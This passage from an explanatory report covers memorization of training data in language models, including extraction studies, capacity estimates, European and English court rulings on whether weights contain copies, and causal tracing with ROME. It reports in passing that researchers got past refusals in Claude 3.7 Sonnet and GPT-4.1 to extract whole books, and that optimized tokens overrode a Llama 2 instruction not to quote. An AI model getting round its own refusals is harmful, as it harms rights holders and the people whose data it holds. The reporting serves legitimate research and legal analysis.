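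Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this kind of check into a formal test. A passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text outside its training data. Results on Wikipedia articles show why passage length matters. The model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54 percent of ten-token passages from its training data. But the false-positive rate, estimated from articles written after its training, was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be predictability. With 50-token passages, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the one match behind the second figure turned out to be text that was in the training data.

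For each book, the researchers set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave any passage in a later book by the same author. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 0.38 per token, so even the most predictable passage of new prose is far below the 0.98 in the first row of the table.

Such low thresholds also separate memorization from practical extraction, which people often treat as the same thing. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The rest of the memorized text has left a detectable mark on the weights, but a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear at a thousand tries per second. The faintest marks are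 open to doubt, since each threshold depends on a single comparison book and on how thoroughly the researchers removed old quotations from it. But 55.6 percent of the novel still passes when the threshold is raised a hundred-thousandfold, so the 2025 study's threshold of 0.1 percent undercounts what the weights hold.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

A subtler objection is that a model's output may come from the prompt and not from the weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) conclude that generating a text does not by itself prove memorization, because people can coerce a language model into producing almost any string, and a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

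In the most obvious case, the prompt contains a passage and tells a chatbot to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tests this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct with 3,000 passages from the model's training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both kinds at the same rate, so repeating a passage on request is not evidence that the model memorized it.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models given extra training on an author's books could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of another book. Cooper (2026) disputes this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The prompts in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contained detailed summaries, about half as long as the excerpts they described and in the same order. The paper counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt, although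 researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A model could produce a five-word match such as "two cups on the table", Cooper's made-up example, without having read the book. The paper removed phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but it didn't run the same procedure on unseen books, so nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is genuine extraction. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

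Cooper also co-wrote most of the recent extraction studies, including the main one here, so one group of researchers has largely set the standards it uses to judge others. But the open models in these studies are available to anyone who wants to repeat the tests.

The sliding-window test prompts the model with the text that precedes a passage, which does not contain the answer but might narrow it down. Longer prompts help the model only with text it has already seen, so this context is not enough on its own. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raises Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5 to nearly 80 percent. Coverage of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which is unfamiliar to the model, remains zero at every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice.

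Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, meet the objection differently, by limiting the prompt's length. Let |*y*| be the number of tokens in a text and |*x**| the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text. They define the compression ratio as

|*y*| / |*x**|

and count the text as memorized if the ratio is greater than 1. An instruction to repeat a sentence fails, because it has to contain the sentence. A search program looks for short prompts, which are usually gibberish. It may miss the shortest one, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

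The test gave plausible results. Pythia 1.4B had memorized nearly half of a set of famous quotations and some sentences from Wikipedia. The program never found a shorter prompt for random strings of tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the training. The test can also detect memorization that a request to complete a text would miss. When the researchers instructed a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused, but adding a few optimized tokens to the prompt still made it produce the quotation. The number of tokens needed was nearly the same as without the instruction. After another team trained a Llama 2 model to forget Harry Potter, almost as many of the correct answers about the series were compressible as before.

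But text that the model has never seen can also pass the test. Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried the test on Llama 2 13B with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which passed, as Schwarzschild and colleagues had found. A remark of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson also passed, although he made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

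One likely reason is that the ratio counts tokens rather than information. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen token in a prompt can carry about 15 bits. A token in a predictable English sentence carries far less, because the model can partly predict it. A short string of gibberish can therefore hold enough information to specify a longer sentence. The compression test rules out plain copying, but a high ratio is evidence of memorization only if comparable new sentences score lower.

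### Which texts stay in the weights

The contrast between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* fits earlier findings. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text, including usernames and phone numbers, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that extraction increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each relationship is roughly log-linear, meaning that every tenfold rise adds about the same amount. In other families of models, the effect of size held up clearly, but the effect of duplicates was less regular.

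*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment with books from Project Gutenberg in which a model with one billion parameters had to be trained on a text about 64 times before it could recite much of it. Larger models needed fewer repetitions. Besides the full copy in Books3, a popular novel appears on the web in many more excerpts and quotations than an obscure one. This probably explains much of the difference between books, though not why Llama 3.1 retains more than Llama 1.

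In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from open models without needing to know it in advance. They also extracted some from ChatGPT, and concluded that training a model to behave as a helpful chatbot does not remove what it has memorized.

Personal details follow the same pattern as books. Hayes and colleagues prompted Pythia with the text that came before phone numbers in its training data, and found that it was more likely to complete the numbers that occurred more often. Adding other people's details to the training data can also make a person's own details easier to extract. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that when researchers trained GPT-2 XL and Gemma 2B on Enron emails mixed with other text, extraction rose as they added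 more personal information.

Even a low probability of extracting a phone number can lead to harm. Nobody would run a thousand prompts to read one paragraph of a novel, but someone looking for a particular person might well run that many to get a phone number. Hayes and colleagues therefore decline to set one acceptable number of tries for every kind of data. But a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a model's producing a correct one is weaker evidence of memorization unless the researcher rules out guessing.

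### Commercial models

The experiments on Llama do not show whether books can also be extracted from commercial products, which have safeguards against reciting them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested this in August and September 2025 with four models and thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States. They gave each model a short snippet from the beginning of a book and none of the book's text after that. Since they could not see the weights or the training data, they counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words.

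The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch, in words | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got past their refusals. The low costs weaken the Hamburg argument that extraction takes disproportionate effort, at least for a famous book.

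Claude also produced over 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But as with the open models, most experiments recovered at most 10 percent of a book. All four models failed at the first step on one of the thirteen books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, and on a novel from July 2025 that the researchers had added as a control.

These figures do not rank the models by how much they have memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the best run. GPT-4.1 scored 4 percent because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which is not evidence that the remaining chapters are missing from its weights. Small percentages can also represent a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book, although it retold the opening in new wording with the right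 characters and events.

Ahmed and colleagues informed the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot, but the procedure still worked on some of the other systems.

### How much fits into the weights

A model is far smaller than the text it learned from, which may seem to rule out all of this. Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can hold by training small ones on random sequences of tokens. Random data contain no grammar and no facts to generalize from, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Their information content is also known exactly. Let *H*(*X*) be the number of bits needed to write down the data *X*, and *H*(*X* | *θ*) the number still needed by someone who has the trained model *θ*. The model has then memorized

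*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *θ*)

bits. As the researchers increased the amount of data, this difference grew and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at 7 terabytes. Even if that text were compressed to a tenth of its size, it would be nearly 200 times too large to fit. The model therefore cannot contain its whole training set, and has room for only about 0.002 bits per token on average.

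But a model need not spread its capacity evenly. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits as an uncompressed file. If the rate holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than any that Morris and colleagues trained, the novel would take up less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the model's capacity. The model could hold more than 100,000 books of that length if it stored nothing else.

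The rate depends on what researchers ask a model to store. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented facts in place of random sequences and found about 2 bits per parameter. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate, that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter when small models memorized random labels.

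Even at the lowest of these rates, a 70-billion-parameter model would have room for about 25,000 novels the length of *Gatsby*. Personal data need much less room. A ten-digit phone number contains at most 33 bits, which would take about ten parameters to store at Morris and colleagues' rate. Linking it to a name takes some more, but any model with billions of parameters is large enough to hold one particular person's number.

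## Court rulings on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, two courts ruled on whether a generative model contains copies of the works it learned from. On 4 November, the High Court in London ruled against Getty Images on this point in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency's case against the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers. In July 2026, the same Munich chamber ruled for GEMA again in a case against the music generator Suno.

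| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs | Music of five songs and one chorus |
| Claim about the model | Making it involved copying, so the result is an infringing copy | It contains the lyrics | It contains the music |
| Evidence of memorization | None for any of the photographs | Lyrics in reply to short questions | Recordings generated from a song's lyrics, style and title |
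| The court's description of the weights | The product of learned patterns and features | Parameters that fix the lyrics reproducibly | Parameters that fix the music as probability values |
| Ruling | Not an infringing copy | A reproduction | A reproduction |

### Lyrics in answer to a simple question

GEMA's lawyers switched off ChatGPT's web search so that it could not look up the lyrics, and asked questions such as "What is the chorus?" They also set up custom versions of the chatbot with the role of a lyrics expert. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, on his blog TechnoLlama, calls the results underwhelming. ChatGPT reproduced 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad" and the first three verses of "Über den Wolken", just over 70 words. For some songs it reproduced only about 15 words, mixed with invented text.

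Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns learned from the whole training set and store no particular text. It added that a model only generates probable sequences of words, so its answers vary.

The court replied that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail", in a translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It could leave this open because EU law defines reproduction to include copying "by any means and in any form". *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains the two conditions the court applied. The work must be fixed in a physical medium, and people must be able to perceive it from that medium, with technical help if necessary. A music CD meets both conditions, even though people need a player to hear it. In the court's view, a language model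 does too, because its weights are stored on a server and the chatbot's interface makes the text readable.

The court inferred the rest from the output. If the model produces the chorus when someone asks for it, and the chorus can't have come from the question, the web or chance, it must have come from the weights. Both conditions are met whether an engineer calls this storage or a learned pattern. The court therefore didn't have to choose between those descriptions. One can't settle that choice from the arithmetic, since the same matrix multiplication can be read as retrieving a fact or as detecting a pattern. The court also didn't need to know where in the network the lyrics were, only that they were "reproducibly contained in the model", in Taylor Wessing's translation.

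The ruling therefore depends on excluding other explanations, and the evidence for doing so is uneven. A model is very unlikely to produce 70 words of a particular song by chance from a prompt that gives little more than its title. A 15-word match is weaker evidence, because it falls well short of the 50 tokens (about 37 words) that researchers normally require, and the court had no comparison with songs that the model had never seen. Memorization is still likely because the lyrics are famous, and models tend to retain texts that occur often in their training data.

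ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright by themselves, but OpenAI's main defence depended on whether the model did too. The EU's exception for text and data mining lets companies copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically, unless the owner has reserved the right. The court accepted that this can cover assembling a training corpus, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there serves no further analysis. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

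Guadamuz accepts the distinction between analysis and memorization but objects to this last step, because memorization can occur but doesn't always. The extraction studies support his factual point, since even a large model had memorized almost nothing of most of the books tested. But a developer cannot easily know before training which works the model will memorize.

Because the court found that the model itself contains the nine lyrics, it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them in its models as well as in its answers. When Guadamuz later asked ChatGPT for "Über den Wolken", ChatGPT refused on copyright grounds. Refusing keeps the lyrics out of the answer, but by the court's reasoning they are still in the weights. According to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI*, the court acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove training data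 from a model, and left it to the provider to find a way to prevent further infringements.

### What Getty did not try to prove

Getty's original case was broader than the one it lost. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not connect the training to the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which a trader commits by importing or distributing infringing copies that someone else has made, typically a shipment of pirated discs.

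For this claim, Getty had to show that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy". It argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Training involves copying photographs, and the model is created through that copying, so Getty argued that the model is an infringing copy from the moment it exists. Getty did not argue that the weights held any of its photographs.

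The judge called this submission "entirely misconceived". She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article" that a trader imports, and that a copy can exist in any electronic medium. But an infringing copy has to be a copy, and she could not see how an article that had never contained the work could be one. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, an earlier case about a games console, in which the court treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held data from a game. The work must therefore have been in the article at some point, even if only very briefly.

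The requirement makes sense because a thing can be made using infringing copies without being one. Suppose a critic writes an essay about ten novels using illegal photocopies of them. She has infringed copyright by using the photocopies, but nobody would call her essay a copy of the novels, and a bookshop that imports it is not importing pirated novels. Getty's theory would have treated a model as an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if it contained no copies.

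The judge relied on expert evidence to decide whether Stable Diffusion had ever contained a photograph, which was a question of fact. The experts described a training set of about 220 terabytes and a model of 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times smaller. They said the model learns statistics and cannot store all its training images. In paragraph 600 of the judgment, which the law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes at length, she concludes that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

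The comparison of sizes shows that the model can't contain all its training images, but it could still contain a few photographs that occurred many times in the training data. The judge accepted that models can memorize some content, such as watermarks that recur on very many images. But Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorized any photograph in the case, and the judge found "no evidence of any Copyright Work having been 'memorized'".

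Most of the difference between London and Munich therefore comes from what the claimants set out to prove. GEMA extracted parts of nine texts from the model and argued that the texts were in it, whereas Getty argued that its claim did not require the model to contain its photographs. If Getty had entered the caption of one of its photographs and received that photograph, the judge's test would have allowed her to find a copy. Taylor Wessing similarly conclude that the two approaches are comparable and "part ways on proof". Accounts that present the Munich judgments as contradicting the English one, such as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), overlook how little Getty had claimed.

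A smaller difference may lie in the law. The English judge treated "patterns and features" as the opposite of a stored copy, while the Munich court held that a pattern can be a stored copy if the work can be reproduced from it. On Getty's evidence, the English judge did not have to choose between these views. A later English court could read paragraph 600 as a finding about one model on one set of evidence, or as a general statement about what weights are. The second reading would put English law in conflict with the Munich rulings and would be hard to reconcile with models that can recite a novel.

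### Six tunes, 338 prompts and the MP3 comparison

In the Suno case GEMA claimed the music of the songs and left the lyrics aside. Suno had trained on millions of complete recordings, including these six, which it had taken from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloads. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in a song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The judgment, published as LG München I (2026) after the court's German name, gives the number of times they entered each prompt:

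| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |

Suno returns two recordings for every prompt, so GEMA could choose from several hundred. It submitted the most striking ones and said that the others infringed as well.

Suno objected that much of the melody came from the lyrics, because the number of syllables and their stress dictate a melody's rhythm and outline. GEMA answered that lyrics determine only which syllables a singer stresses. Lyrics probably constrain a tune more than GEMA admitted, since one song's words often don't fit another song's melody. But they don't specify pitches, and many tunes fit the same verse, so a recognizable melody must have come mostly from the model.

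The selection of recordings is a more serious problem. It would hardly matter with text, because a chance match of fifty tokens of unfamiliar prose is practically impossible even in 176 attempts. Nobody has a comparable figure for how likely a new disco tune is to remind a listener of an old one, and the best of 352 attempts may resemble a famous song more than a typical attempt does. The evidence for "Mambo No. 5", obtained after four prompts, is therefore stronger than the evidence for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". As a control, it could have helped to enter the lyrics of songs released after the training and ask listeners how often the results resembled the real tunes.

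According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court refused Suno's requests for expert evidence, and the judges compared the music themselves. In places Suno's version had a minor sixth where the original had a major sixth, but the judges found that such changes did not break the connection to the original. They inferred that the works were in the model.

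The court also had to explain how a model can contain a recording that it has broken up and partly discarded. Suno cuts audio into slices of 10 to 50 milliseconds and turns each into tokens that describe features such as volume and timbre, deliberately losing some detail. The court compared this to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard part of the sound or image, and held that probability values can fix a work as such a file does. It did not matter to the court that the same prompt leads to different songs. The network computes the same probabilities whenever it gets the same input, and the songs vary because the system then selects from those probabilities at random.

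The MP3 comparison disproves the argument that lost detail excludes a copy, as the JPEG of a face did in the dispute over personal data. But it doesn't show that a model contains any particular song. An MP3 file holds a known song and plays it every time. A model has one set of weights for everything it has learned, retains few of its training recordings in recognizable form, and needs a suitable prompt to reproduce one. The evidence that it retains a particular song has to come from its outputs.

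Suno also told the court that its weights did not have room for even 1 percent of the training data, and asked why a model with so little space would have kept these six songs. But even a thousandth of several million recordings is several thousand recordings. All six songs are old hits with many uploads online, so they are among those one would expect a model to retain.

The number of prompts helped Suno on another claim. German law gives authors a separate right to make a work available to the public, which applies only if people can access the work whenever they choose. According to PPC Land, the court held that Suno's service does not meet this requirement if a user may need 176 attempts. GEMA won instead on a more general right of communication to the public. A model can thus contain a reproduction of a work even though users cannot reliably retrieve it.

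### What should count as a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann had argued for much the same position as the Munich court before any of these judgments. In *The Files are in the Computer*, they write that a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. They argue that such a model is itself a copy under US copyright law, which includes any material object from which a machine can make the work perceptible. On their account, the copying happens during training and an output only reveals it, so filtering the outputs does not remove the copy from the model.

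Their definition fits the OpenAI case better than the Suno case, because a tune that is recognizable despite altered intervals may not be a near-exact copy. The Munich court could go beyond near-exact copies because German law also protects authors against adaptations of their works.

Guadamuz accepts that a reproduction can exist inside a model but would base the legal test on the model's outputs, because he considers them the only evidence that it has memorized anything. This is true of commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. With open weights, researchers can find evidence of memorization by measuring the probability the model assigns to a passage, without generating any text.

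Wyczik (2025) rejects the Munich reasoning more thoroughly, arguing in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court treated statistical correlations as if they were fixed copies. He proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. He warns that without a limit like this, the concept of reproduction could grow until even a link to a work counts as a copy.

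His proposal might not have helped OpenAI, because asking a chatbot for song lyrics is a normal use. It would matter more for a model that reproduces a book only when researchers use special methods. But it makes the legal status of the weights depend on the product around them. The same file would be a copy in a chatbot that provides lyrics on request, but not once the company adds a filter that blocks them.

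Wyczik also cites the estimate that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and infers that they cannot store entire works word for word. This does not follow, because the limit applies to the training data as a whole, and even a billion-parameter model, the size he uses as his example, has ample room for some complete novels, let alone song lyrics.

His criticism of the evidence is stronger. He writes that courts should demand proof that an extraction is repeatable, that it yields long passages, and that the model assigns those passages unusual probabilities. The studies of books in open models show that such tests are feasible. The tests could have shown which of the nine lyrics the models had clearly memorized and which were doubtful. A court could order a company to run them on its own weights.

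Wyczik's last argument is a defence for models that do contain copies. An EU directive permits the incidental inclusion of a work in "other material", and he thinks this could cover rare, unintended memorization. The Munich court rejected the defence because it read the law as requiring the other material to be a work too. Wyczik notes that the directive does not call the other material a work. He may be right about the wording, but anyone who relies on this defence has to concede that the model includes the lyrics.

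Mark Lemley, a law professor who worked with Cooper on the study of books in open models, returned to the question with him in November 2026. They expect courts to settle on a functional test based on how easily someone can extract a work from a model, but they find that result unsatisfying.

Courts already consider how much text can be extracted from a model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case from June 2025, the plaintiffs' expert could not get any Llama model to output more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books, even with adversarial prompts. Taylor Wessing reports that the judge concluded nobody could use Llama to read the books. He was deciding whether the training was fair use and did not rule on whether the weights were copies. But applying the same test to that question would make Llama a copy of *Harry Potter* and not of the plaintiffs' books, which agrees with the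 extraction studies.

A court can apply a functional test without a theory of what weights are. But ease of extraction is a matter of degree and depends on who is trying. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized far more of *The Da Vinci Code* than anyone could extract in 100,000 tries, so the law would have to set a number of tries, and no number is obviously right. A better extraction method could also turn a lawful model into an unlawful copy without changing its weights.

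### The appeals and the Gemini opinion

None of the three judgments settles whether weights contain copies. Getty's appeal came before the Court of Appeal on 10 November 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The court will decide whether a model can be an infringing copy because of how it was made. It is unlikely to decide how English law treats a memorized photograph, because Getty did not try to prove that the model had memorized one. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) also discusses the limits of the appeal.

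OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), lists the case without a date for a decision. According to The Freelance, the Suno judgment could still be appealed on 7 September 2026.

Many lawyers had hoped for an answer from the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company runs news websites in Hungary and complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles. The Munich court said in 2025 that the case would clarify the law, but saw no need to refer questions of its own.

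On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, recommended that it leave the questions about training unanswered. His reasons, summarized in the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), are that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers.

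The main advice in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concerns articles that Gemini fetches from the web while it answers a question. A chatbot can repeat such an article even if its weights contain nothing of it, so a ruling on this point would not settle whether the model memorized it. The opinion also has a section on "the trained model in itself", but this belongs to a part on training that Szpunar considers hypothetical and includes only to assist the Court, and he warns that some of his views there are provisional. The opinion does not bind the Court. If the judges follow it, they will rule on Gemini's answers and leave open whether the weights contain copies. The next opportunity to decide that question may be a referral from the Munich appeal.

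### Why a copy is not the same as personal data

Even a final ruling that weights contain copies would not decide whether they contain personal data. Copyright law covers the reproduction of a protected work, or a protected part of one, while the GDPR covers information that relates to an identifiable living person. The lyrics of "Über den Wolken", a song about flying, are a protected work but reveal nothing about anyone's private life. A private citizen's phone number is personal data, although nobody holds copyright in it.

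The two also differ in what the model has to output. A chatbot that says in its own words where the subject of a newspaper profile lives gives out information about that person without reproducing the article. The information can also be false, as when a chatbot attributes a verse it invented to a living songwriter. GEMA complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to real songwriters, but the court dismissed this part of the case, which rested on the writers' general personality rights.

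Copyright and data protection law also differ on the burden of proof. Getty lost because it had no evidence of memorization. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a company that calls its model anonymous has to document why, so a similar lack of evidence would count against the company. Whether weights contain personal data can also depend on who holds them, whereas weights that reproduce a lyric are a reproduction regardless of the holder.

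The Munich court's answer to the argument about patterns does carry over. OpenAI made nearly the same argument as the Hamburg Commissioner, and the court found that learned relationships between words can still contain a whole verse. If so, they can also contain a sentence about Mia Müller.

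## Tracing and editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower

An engineer who wants to correct a fact by changing a model's weights has to decide which ones to change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed what has since become the usual procedure, which is to find the layers that matter most when the model recalls a fact and then rewrite weights in one of them. The paper's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), made the language model GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

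### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

ROME builds on an idea about MLP layers from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). In the sum *x*₁*w*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ from the Michael Jordan example, each *x*ᵢ measures how strongly a token's vector matches one of several thousand learned patterns. Geva and colleagues call the patterns keys and the rows *w*ᵢ values, by analogy with a memory that returns a stored value for the right key.

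To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers picked ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence openings that matched it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to openings that end in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. The top word was almost never the one that actually followed the key's best-matching opening in the lower ten layers, but in the upper layers it was in up to 3.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random guess.

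This is a memory only in a loose sense. A typical input activates hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. The patterns were recurring phrases and topics rather than facts about the world. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this picture but calls it "one interpretation" of the layer.

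In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in BERT, an older and smaller model that fills in blanks. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ____." For each neuron in the MLP layers, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how much the probability of "Dublin" responded at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of the same fact.

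This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864. The researchers had adjusted their cut-off until the average for each relation lay between two and five, so the number reflects that choice. The effects of changing the neurons are better evidence that they matter. Switching a fact's neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, so most of it remained. Doubling their activation raised the probability by 31 percent. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, but never when they changed random neurons instead.

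They had examined only the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so they would have missed any contribution from the layers that process the word "Ireland".

### Three runs of one sentence

Meng and colleagues searched every token and every layer, with a method they call causal tracing. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" with "Paris". Tracing this fact takes three kinds of run:

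1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "Eiffel Tower". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and "Paris" becomes less probable.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

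The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability it brings back:

indirect effect = *P*(Paris, restored) − *P*(Paris, corrupted).

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of "Paris", *P*(Paris, clean) − *P*(Paris, corrupted). Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring a clean state raises that probability most. The noise has to be about three times as large as the normal variation between starting vectors, because weaker noise hardly lowers the probability and leaves little to restore.

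Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Meng and colleagues found that the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent, a total effect they reported as 18.6 percentage points.

| What they restored | Token | Layer with the largest effect | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
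| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last of the subject | Around 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last of the subject | Not given | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last of the prompt | Around 32 | About 8 points |

The effect at the end of the prompt was expected, because the model computes its answer from the last token's final vector, so restoring that vector restores the answer completely. The new finding was the effect at the end of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Tower" cannot depend on the later words "in the city of". Whatever the middle layers add at "Tower" must be information about the tower that could be useful for many continuations.

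A hidden state contains everything the earlier layers have added, so the 8.7 points for layer 15 do not measure that layer's contribution alone. The researchers restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. The decisive information seems to build up over many layers.

A further experiment gave stronger evidence of the MLPs' role. The researchers restored a clean state at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. A clean state in an early layer therefore helps only because MLPs in later layers process it, and that processing is complete by the higher layers.

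From this, the researchers hypothesized that the MLPs in the middle layers supply what the model associates with the subject. This matches the account of recall in the Michael Jordan example.

Individual facts can differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". The peak can also change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) found it at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three sentences about the Eiffel Tower and Paris.

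### Deriving the edit

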